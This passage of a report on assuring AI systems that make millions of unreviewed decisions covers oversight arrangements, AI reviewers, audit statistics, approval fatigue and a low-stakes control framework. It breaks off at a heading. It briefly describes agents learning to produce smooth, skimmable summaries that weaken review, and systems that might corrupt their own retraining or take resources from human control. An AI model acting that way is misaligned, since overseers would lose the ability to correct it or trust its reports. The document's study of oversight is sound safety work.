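# Assuring the safety of AI systems that make millions of unexamined decisions a day

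## Systems that decide too often for anyone to check

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system does acceptably little harm, and acting when the evidence shows otherwise. When an AI system makes a few hundred decisions a day, a person can read every one. Many systems now make millions, and their operators read a tiny share. The safety case for such a system has to rest on measured performance, testing thorough enough to expose rare errors, and how quickly the operator can fix faults.

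An operational AI system is one in live use whose outputs take effect. The definition leaves out systems still under development and systems that only advise a person who then decides. Live use starts before a full launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates deployment from "at least partial working operation", so a trial on 1% of a firm's customers counts. An unexamined decision is one that takes effect without any person having looked at it individually, even if somebody approved the system, wrote its instructions and studied last week's totals.

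### Four kinds in use

Fraud scoring on card payments has the largest volume of the four. *Security at network scale* (Fabara, 2026) describes a Visa tool that weighs more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds, before the payment goes through. An older PaymentsJournal article, *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*, says the result is a score from 1 to 99, which Visa sends to the cardholder's bank, and the bank approves or rejects the payment. Visa's score alone is therefore advice, but the exchange is too fast for a bank employee to take part, so for safety purposes the system is the score and the bank's response together. Visa's networks processed 257.5 billion transactions in the year to September 2025, about 705 million a day (*Annual Report 2025*, 2025), and 72 billion from April to June 2026, roughly 790 million a day (*Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

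Content moderation decisions are easier to count in Europe than elsewhere because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for a 180-day period in 2026. That is about 21 million decisions a day, 43% of them fully automated. Many of these decisions concern shopping and have little to do with speech. Maynard, who re-aggregated the Commission's data in *DSA Transparency Database*, notes that Google Shopping has hundreds of millions of product delistings a month. On TikTok alone, automated tools removed 178 million videos worldwide in the first three months of 2026, or just under 2 million a day, according to the South African news site IT-Online.

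A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools to read files, run commands and edit code, taking in each result before it continues. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of traffic from one such product, GitHub Copilot, in June 2026 and counted 761 million model calls in 13 million sessions. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, adds that the study's data span a single week and include 774.7 million tool calls, about 111 million a day, and that the agents themselves initiated 87% of the model calls. A colleague would normally review the work only at the pull request, a proposed change to a body of code, when the commands that produced it have already run. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub counted 110 million agent-started pull requests in September 2026, or 3.7 million a day.

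Insurance claims arrive far more slowly than card payments. According to Dimension Labs' *Lemonade Insurance Analysis*, the US insurer Lemonade discloses that it has about 3 million customers and settles about 55% of claims with no human involved. If customers averaged one claim a year each, about 4,500 claims a day would be settled this way. A few hundred people could read those at half an hour apiece, whereas no workforce could read every card payment. Claims go unexamined because reading them would add cost and delay. Lemonade pays more than half of its claims instantly, according to Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary*, and it could not do that if a person had to read each one first.

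### An invented example: 2 million account actions a day

Suppose a company's AI system takes 2 million actions a day on customer accounts. It resets passwords, approves address changes, and locks accounts that a thief seems to have taken over. The company and its figures are fictional, but the volume is close to that of TikTok's automated removals.

A serious error is a wrong decision that does real harm, which in this example means wrongly locking a customer out of an account. The system makes one serious error in every 10,000 actions, or 200 a day. The company does not know this rate and can only estimate it, so much of the work of assurance goes into making a good estimate.

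A person needs 30 seconds to check one action. Checking all 2 million would take 60 million seconds, or about 16,700 hours of work every day. That is some 2,080 people on eight-hour shifts, without breaks, and closer to 2,900 on the payroll once they work five days in seven. (At Visa's current volume, the same 30 seconds per transaction would occupy more than 800,000 people.)

Checkers would also have to stay alert for errors they rarely see. Each would review 960 actions a shift and encounter a serious error about once every ten shifts, or two working weeks.

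### Three arrangements of oversight

Under case-by-case approval, no decision takes effect until a person has agreed to it. This is what "human in the loop" usually means. For example, a developer might confirm each command before a coding agent runs it. The invented company would need 2,080 people to approve its decisions this way.

Under live supervision, decisions take effect by default, while a person watches and can step in. For example, a developer lets an agent run and interrupts it when it starts doing something odd.

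When people oversee a system through totals and samples, they see counts, rates and charts, and read a small selection of decisions, mostly after the fact. They can still stop the system, but not a particular decision.

Whether a person supervises a system live or oversees it by totals depends more on the system's speed than on the person's job title. The invented system takes about 23 actions a second, averaged over the day, and a person can check two a minute. An employee watching that stream with a stop button can't follow individual actions, and is in practice watching totals. One product can fall under all three arrangements, depending on who uses it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions to study how much autonomy people grant to agents. It found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working alone for longer, which is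 one sign of a wider trend towards less review.

Some people doubt that totals and samples count as oversight at all. Emre Kazim, a co-founder of the AI-governance company Holistic AI, argued in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that supervising such systems one decision at a time is "a comforting fiction", and listed automated account lockouts among the failures that spread before anyone notices. The arithmetic above supports this, but Kazim also dismissed the weekly review and the sampled audit. He wanted independent AI systems to do the monitoring, under rules and thresholds that people set. Governance vendors sell this kind of product, which is a reason for some care, and he seems to dismiss sampling too quickly. A sample cannot stop an action in progress, but an AI reviewer, meaning a separate model that checks another system's decisions and flags or blocks some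 of them, makes mistakes of its own. People have to measure those mistakes against careful human judgement, and at this volume they can judge only a sample.

### Why automated errors repeat

Organisations built their existing ways of catching bad decisions around human decision-makers. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis et al., 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes the usual chain of authority. The board sets strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules, using discretion where they are silent or unclear. Compliance staff check that the front line does this properly, and internal auditors report to the board on the whole arrangement. When an AI system replaces the front-line staff, developers encode the managers' objective in software and the system derives its own detailed rules from data. There is no longer a clerk to use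 discretion or notice that a customer's case is unusual, and auditors can no longer ask the person who made a decision why they made it.

That description fits a model trained for a single prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay, better than it fits a current language model, which an operator can instruct in plain words to take care with unusual cases. Both kinds of model, however, repeat their errors. If a clerk misunderstands the rule for customers who have just bought a new phone, the clerk gets some dozens of cases wrong, but a customer who rings back may well reach a colleague who gets it right. An AI system with the same misunderstanding gets it wrong for every customer with a new phone, and is likely to get it wrong again when the customer retries. The hypothetical system also works fast, at about 83,000 actions an hour, so a fault that affects one action in a hundred would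 lock out about 830 people in that hour, more than are locked out in four ordinary days.

The contrast isn't absolute. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge ample evidence of bias in human decisions, and a prejudice shared by a whole department will recur from clerk to clerk. Rao and colleagues point out that the outputs of current AI systems typically vary even when the input stays the same. A fault may therefore raise the chance of error across a whole class of customers rather than cause an error for every one of them. Such a fault is harder to identify because an investigator who reruns a failed case may get the correct result.

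Uniformity also has an advantage. One correction to the model can fix every later case of the same kind, whereas 2,080 clerks would each have to learn the new rule.

### Four measures

Four quantities recur throughout the work. The examples use the invented system, with made-up results for an AI reviewer and for a test.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The share of all decisions that are serious errors | 200 wrongful lockouts in 2 million actions: 0.01% |
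| False-negative rate | The share of truly bad decisions that a reviewer lets through | The reviewer passes 40 of the 200 wrongful lockouts: 20% |
| False-positive rate | The share of good decisions that a reviewer wrongly flags | The reviewer flags about 20,000 of the 1,999,800 good actions: 1% |
| 95% upper bound | The highest error rate still compatible with the test results at 95% confidence | People check 30,000 randomly chosen actions and find no serious error: about 1 in 10,000 |

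If the true rate of serious errors were 1 in 10,000, the chance of drawing 30,000 actions without one would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. If the company finds no serious errors in 30,000 actions, it can therefore rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If it tested only 3,000 actions and found no serious errors, the upper bound would be about 1 in 1,000.

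An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Social Media Today reported TikTok's own figure that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU proved correct in the second half of 2025, which leaves 2.4% of those decisions wrong. TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads worldwide, according to figures in IT-Online. If 2.4% of those removals were mistaken, TikTok would wrongly remove roughly 1.2 in every 10,000 uploads, close to the invented system's error rate. The same performance can look two hundred times better or worse depending on the denominator, and neither rate counts the harmful videos that stayed up.

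The method of counting errors matters too. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, equal to 4.8% of that quarter's removals and twice the share of mistakes in the EU figure. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because they cover different regions and periods, but an outsider who saw only one would get a rather different idea of the system depending on which it was.

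### The steps of the work

Someone who has to run such a system, or judge whether its operator runs it safely, would take the work in roughly this order:

1. Decide which decisions may go unexamined. Much depends on the low-stakes condition: that no small number of decisions can do much harm before the operator can correct the system.
2. Choose what to measure, and set the limits beyond which the operator must act.
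3. Test the system before release, and go on testing while it takes over live work in stages.
4. Have an AI reviewer check every decision, and find out how often the reviewer is wrong.
5. Estimate the true error rate from an audit sample, a set of decisions that the operator picks by a known rule and that people check carefully.
6. Look for faults that show only across many decisions. Among them are drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how well it handles them, and common-mode failure, in which one fault produces the same error in many decisions at once.
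7. Stop, undo and repair bad decisions. The figure to keep down is the correction time, from the first bad decision to the moment the system stops making such decisions, and a common means is rollback, the return of a live system to an earlier version.
8. Show regulators, customers and other outsiders the evidence that the system is safe, in a form that they can check for themselves.

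## How much is decided without review, and where that is heading

Those who expect people to oversee AI systems less closely are predicting both that the systems will take on more complex work, with longer tasks and more steps between human instructions, and that people will examine a smaller share of what the systems do. Either could happen without the other. Fraud-scoring systems are fairly simple, but nobody checks their scores payment by payment, and a firm could in principle pay staff to check every step of a very complicated system.

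People already review almost no card payments. The share of coding agents' decisions that people review is still changing, and the companies that sell these agents publish figures on it, so most of the evidence is about software work.

### Longer tasks with more steps

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In February 2026 Anthropic cited a METR estimate of nearly 5 hours for its Claude Opus 4.5 model. By June, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure with its existing tasks. These tests measure what models can do when no user interrupts and nothing real is at stake, so they don't show what people let models do in practice.

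Records of actual use show slower growth in the same direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a language model to read the transcripts and estimate what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27%, though Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in deployment may reach users at once, without the chance for review that a draft allows.

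A prompt in these sessions set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The study left out non-interactive use, in which an agent runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and it is presumably the least supervised.

The company's own engineers moved further in this direction, and did so earlier. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a study of those engineers, reports that the number of consecutive actions the AI took without human input rose by 116% in six months, to about 21. Human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers are in "a privileged position", with early access to the newest tools, so other firms may change later or less. The forecast of more complex work looks sound, at least for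 software.

### A smaller share examined

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy gives the most detailed account of how closely people watch agents. It drew partly on Claude Code sessions, which show a piece of work from start to finish but cover only one product. It also used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms use to build on its models. That sample covers thousands of customers, but each call appears without the rest of its session. A model classified the data because privacy constraints kept staff from reading it.

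Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of that gap may exist because developers who distrust agents are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. The product also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

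Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's instruction to the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets the two findings together as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of a safety check. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they bring harder tasks, which need more steering.

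The longest turns also grew. The agent's working time at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Because growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thought people were probably granting more autonomy gradually, at levels existing models could already handle. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

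In the API sample, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifying model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. If this pattern holds over time, there will be less review as work becomes more complex, even if nobody decides to review less.

Figures from the second half of 2026 mostly show the same trend. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. In June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. On 14 August, Anthropic changed the default for individual and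 team subscribers so that an AI reviewer approves or blocks actions in place of the user. These subscribers now have to opt in to the step-by-step approval that people in the February study were opting out of.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that the public should be able to follow, among other things, how well AI developers oversee their agents. Anthropic's own agents already make too many decisions for people to read. Yang (杨), in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported the company's results for August: about 30,000 agents worked at once, and agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Reading a billion decisions at 30 seconds each would take more than 33,000 people working eight hours a day, every day of the month. Live monitoring blocked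 about 21,000 decisions, or one in 47,000. Yang notes that this is not an error rate, because it counts only what the monitor stopped.

Employees do read some of this output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many had started building tools to monitor the agents.

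Code review is under the same pressure. Output per Anthropic engineer tripled in the year to March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), so the same reviewing time would have to cover three times as much code. The company wrote that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. By October it wrote roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the team said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of that codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Claude's share of the writing doesn't show how much code people review, but a reviewer who wrote none of a program has less to go on when judging a change to it.

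Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated reviewer handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. The figures don't show how many of these a person also reviewed, or how carefully. Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance "a serious risk" because a team could take a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety.

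The clearest evidence against the forecast of less review comes from customers. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, described two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they already let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or were working towards it. In August, 56% said this. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

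A nineteen-point fall in a month is large for a real change of plans. The two surveys reached separate, self-selected groups, and only about 118 of the August respondents had agents in use, so chance alone could move the August figure by about nine points either way. But the figure also fell among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so a different mix of job roles doesn't explain the drop.

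These results are compatible because firms can keep human review at a few points and drop it elsewhere. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. A firm can require a person to approve every release and still leave the hundreds of commands behind each one unexamined.

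Examining a smaller share of actions is not bad in itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. More reliable systems need less oversight, while faster systems and higher stakes increase the need. Suppose the invented company's system doubled its volume to 4 million actions a day and halved its error rate. It would still wrongly lock out 200 customers a day, and the same auditors would see half the share of actions they saw before. Whether oversight would be worse depends on whether the auditors could still detect a change in the error rate.

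Apart from the customer survey, almost all of these numbers come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents and automated reviewers and so gain if long unsupervised runs seem normal. Software is also unusually easy to oversee from a distance, as Anthropic points out, because people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. The company expects trust in agents to develop more slowly in fields like law or medicine, where checking an output can take as much expertise as producing it.

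### What a 93% approval rate can show

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, and 97% according to the company's August figures. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

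The approval rate alone doesn't establish that. Suppose one prompt in a thousand concerns a dangerous command. An attentive user who refuses only dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of prompts, and a user who never reads them will approve 100%. If the approval rate is 93%, users could have been very careful and refused every dangerous command, or they could have taken no care and refused 7% of prompts only because they had changed their minds about the task. Judging their care requires their false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous commands they approve, and measuring that requires knowing in advance which commands are dangerous.

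Anthropic commissioned such a measurement from a research vendor. Partway through a coding session with each of 1,053 paid testers, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, a false-negative rate of about 86%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

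Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since people who had seen few prompts still let through five dangerous commands in six. This is the main argument that approval prompts were never good protection. On these numbers, a firm that drops them loses a check that worked about one time in seven. The prompts may also have done harm by annoying people into switching off all checks.

The experiment probably understates what a careful person can do. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, while a developer guarding a production database would have more reason to read carefully. Anthropic also published the result while arguing for its new default. But in March it wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, handing over to its AI reviewer is "arguably a regression", and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes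 to production systems themselves.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may reject plans more out of preference than because of danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions either. But the difference suggests that people engage more when they can tell what they are agreeing to.

### How overseeing can wear down the overseer

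Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly, in their August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation". The more of a job an automatic system does, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less the operator knows about the current state of the process. Yet the operator must take over in the rare, difficult cases, for which automation has left them least prepared.

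Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents, which produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can absorb them. The person checking them is usually also trying to get a job done, and under that load people fall back on quick judgements. They show automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, a tendency to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. Over months they do less of the underlying work, so their skill fades and they become worse at noticing problems.

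The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review harder still. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers treat approval as evidence that the work was right.

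Some of these steps have better support than others. The testers' falling catch rate is direct evidence of fatigue within a session. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting loss of skill mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and on developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users doesn't fit easily with a simple story of decline, although it doesn't show that those users catch more errors.

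Mitchell and colleagues propose designing AI systems and workplaces around the needs of the human overseer. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's, require explicit verification before consequential steps, and group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and bar them from giving approvals they benefit from. Both could plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may come to dislike systems that make them think harder.

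Planting errors would suit the hypothetical company because its checkers would seldom see a real wrongful lockout. If the company planted one false case in every hundred, a checker would see nine or ten a shift, and the company would know each checker's catch rate within days.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a longer plan unfolds. They partly accept that better tools will help, but argue that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is tired or lacks the expertise. Anthropic's case against prompts is in some ways compatible with theirs, since a bare command in a pop-up window, in the middle of other work, is the kind of design Mitchell and colleagues criticise. But Anthropic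 hands most of the checking to a machine, while Mitchell and colleagues want the person's task redesigned so that the person can do it.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial from October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and make a policy recommendation. For each of five decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, which was picked at random without the participants' knowledge. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

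Both options were defensible, so the participants weren't making mistakes by agreeing, and 50 people is a small sample. But these were experts making the large judgement calls that a firm would keep for people if it delegated everything else, and they provided little independent judgement. A log recording human approval of such decisions would make oversight look stronger than it was. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and its findings are unflattering to the company's product, which is some reason to trust it.

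### What could slow or reverse the trend

Incidents are the most obvious reason for caution. Among Plumb's respondents whose organisations test agents or AI features before release, 61% had, in the previous year, seen at least one pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. The survey doesn't establish that these failures caused the new caution, but they do give the affected firms a reason to keep a person involved at release.

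Concern about the pace of AI development could slow the growth in complexity. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and stronger safety oversight, according to Plumb. Such a slowdown would delay more capable agents, but it would not give people more time to read the output of existing ones.

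Liability gives companies a reason to have people review decisions, while the cost of reviewers gives them a reason not to. The invented company would need 2,900 people to approve decisions case by case. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $87 million a year. The system wrongly locks out 73,000 customers a year. If reviewers caught every one, approval would pay for itself once a wrongful lockout cost the company about $1,200 in compensation and lost business. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, the threshold would be about $8,800. Courts or regulators could in principle make wrongful lockouts that expensive, but the company would then have at least as strong a reason to lower its error rate or buy an AI reviewer as to hire 2,900 people.

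The law can also require human oversight regardless of cost, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Firms can formally comply by having people approve decisions without thinking about them, so the requirement's effect depends on whether regulators ask how many bad decisions the overseers catch.

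## Deciding which decisions may go unexamined

An operator that cannot have people read every decision must choose which ones take effect unread. For those decisions, it can learn how often the system is right, but usually not why. People have long disputed in medicine, and more recently in AI, whether a good record is enough without an explanation.

### Performance without understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argues that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing should count for more than explanation. Doctors had evidence that aspirin relieved pain, and prescribed it for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They also have evidence that lithium steadies mood, though they still don't know for certain why. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast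 cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London therefore thinks that choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it puts patients at risk. He would still require regulators to confine a system to the tasks on which testers have validated it, and operators to keep auditing it as circumstances change.

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that to trust a system, people need to be able to run it at will and watch what it does, and that this is enough. Being able to read its workings, on this view, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Patients with a new pacemaker, for example, check their pulse by hand at first and stop as they gain experience with the device. But the argument depends on how closely the tests match actual use. A tester with plenty of samples from actual use can estimate performance directly. Without them, the tester has to infer performance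 from substitute tasks. Shen accepts that readable models have advantages here, since they can need less data and cope better when nobody has specified exactly what the system should do.

David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants society to govern what a system is optimised for. As Quartz reports, he thinks simplifying a model until people can follow it would throw away the complexity that makes it useful. People who know nothing about neural networks can still decide whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety, and companies can then optimise for the answer. He still sees a use for transparency, which he calls "a tool, not an end in itself" in the Berkman Klein Center's *how technology affects our ideas* (2019).

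Under Weinberger's proposal, the invented company might declare that it will accept one wrongful lockout for every 20 thefts it stops. Its 200 wrongful lockouts a day would then be acceptable if the system stopped at least 4,000 thefts a day. Outsiders could debate that ratio without seeing the model, but they would need evidence that the system achieves it. A customer who has lost an account will probably also want to know why. Quartz similarly concedes that people will always want to understand some failures individually, such as the loss of a satellite.

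Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes reliance on performance without fully endorsing it. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, uses "operational rigor" to mean the testing, monitoring and robust design that make a system dependable in practice. In aeronautics, this work keeps aircraft within limits that engineers already understand. In AI, theory predicts little about when systems will fail, so operational rigor "substitutes for" understanding. Nguyen explains that this substitute can fail because a high test score may depend on a cue that is missing in use. Image classifiers, for example, recognise cows much better on grass than on a beach. For powerful systems that could cause catastrophic harm, Nguyen puts understanding first. Preventing such harm "requires more than benchmark performance", because people need to know whether a system keeps its intended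 objective outside its training conditions.

The best-known case against black boxes is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow. She calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. With structured data (tables of meaningful features such as age or number of late payments), simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

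Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. Longer forms are also more prone to error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), a blog post on Rudin's paper, explains why to expect similar results elsewhere. Where data permit many different models of about equal accuracy, at least one is often interpretable.

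Rudin does not accept explanations of a black box as a substitute for an interpretable model. The explanations usually come from a second model built to imitate the first, and if the two agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong. Even if the second model always matches the first, it may use different features. An operator that adds an explanation model to its lockout system also has two models to troubleshoot.

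Rudin discusses a case in which researchers found that a neural network for reading x-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed this. London's rule would be to validate the network on data from varied settings, where such a shortcut is likely to stop working. Either method could catch the fault, but validation catches it only if someone happens to choose a setting where the word doesn't predict the disease.

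London's argument is strongest when the operator later learns how its decisions turned out, as researchers do by following patients in a trial. Account lockouts come fairly close to meeting this condition, since locked-out customers tend to complain. But thieves study an account-security system and change their methods, so evidence about its performance goes out of date faster than evidence about a drug like aspirin.

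Rudin's argument applies to the decision to lock an account so far as it uses structured data, such as the device, the country and the time since the last login. The company should at least build a readable model and compare it with the current one. The argument applies less clearly to requests that customers write in their own words. Rudin wrote that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience was in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and it predates current language models. She also argues that a good readable model is hard to game, because improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That doesn't hold for thieves, who would avoid whatever triggers a lock, but the company could read its own model without publishing it.

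Using an interpretable model doesn't require anyone to review its individual decisions. An engineer who has studied a model's three rules knows how they apply to every customer, so examining the rules partly replaces examining the cases. Rudin's proposed mandate would forbid black boxes only for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and she warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

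Rudin limits her demand to high-stakes decisions, and Nguyen no longer relies on performance alone when the harm could be catastrophic. Both positions therefore depend on what makes a decision low-stakes.

### When only the average matters

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than the operator needs to collect new data and retrain it. The definition also excludes situations where the system could quickly corrupt its own retraining or take resources out of human control.

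In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said he liked this condition because it is a fact about the system's environment, not its algorithm. The condition is that nothing in that environment can go badly wrong very fast. An operator can therefore lower the stakes without changing the model, by adding delays, limits and ways to undo actions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes such a setup for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It then sends back a report, and the developers reset the datacentre.

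Christiano's condition has a mathematical form with three symbols:

- ρ (rho) is the most that one step can matter. It is the largest difference in expected value between two outputs the system could give at that step, if it behaved well ever after.
- k is the latency, or how long learning takes. The operator can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to act at step t + k.
- T is the total number of steps.

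The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an equally capable system that does what people want, to at most a constant multiple of ρk√T.

We can bound the total shortfall by starting with the well-behaved system at every step and replacing it with the actual system one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the shortfall, so a system that never learned could fall short by as much as ρT over T steps.

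The second part shows why learning reduces T to √T. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model a little after each error. Let η be the size of the adjustments, D the distance from the starting settings to the best ones, and G the steepest slope of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. In the standard analysis, the total shortfall is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The first term is the shortfall from learning too slowly, and the second is the shortfall from overreacting to feedback. The best choice of η makes the two terms equal, so their sum is DG√T. Since G grows in proportion to the stakes, this gives ρ√T when the delay is a single step.

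Now let one step be one day, and let ρ be the most harm that a day's decisions can do. The company retrains every night, so k is 1. Ignoring constant factors, the total shortfall after 100 days is about 10ρ, or a daily average of about ρ/10. After 400 days, the daily average is about ρ/20.

If retraining took a week, k would be 7, and the formula would give an average of 0.7ρ after 100 days. This is more pessimistic than necessary, because the best possible bound under a delay grows with the square root of the delay, according to Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). That bound would make the average about 0.26ρ.

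Suppose the company counts only wrongful lockouts as harm. With no limit on the system, a disastrous day could produce 2 million of them, and the bound after 100 days would be 200,000 a day, a thousand times the actual rate. If the company allows at most 10,000 locks a day, ρ falls to 10,000 and the bound to about 1,000 a day, still five times the actual rate. The formula is therefore a poor way to estimate an error rate, but it is more useful for finding what to change, because it shows that the limit reduced the worst case two-hundredfold without improving the model.

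### Where the bound stops protecting anyone

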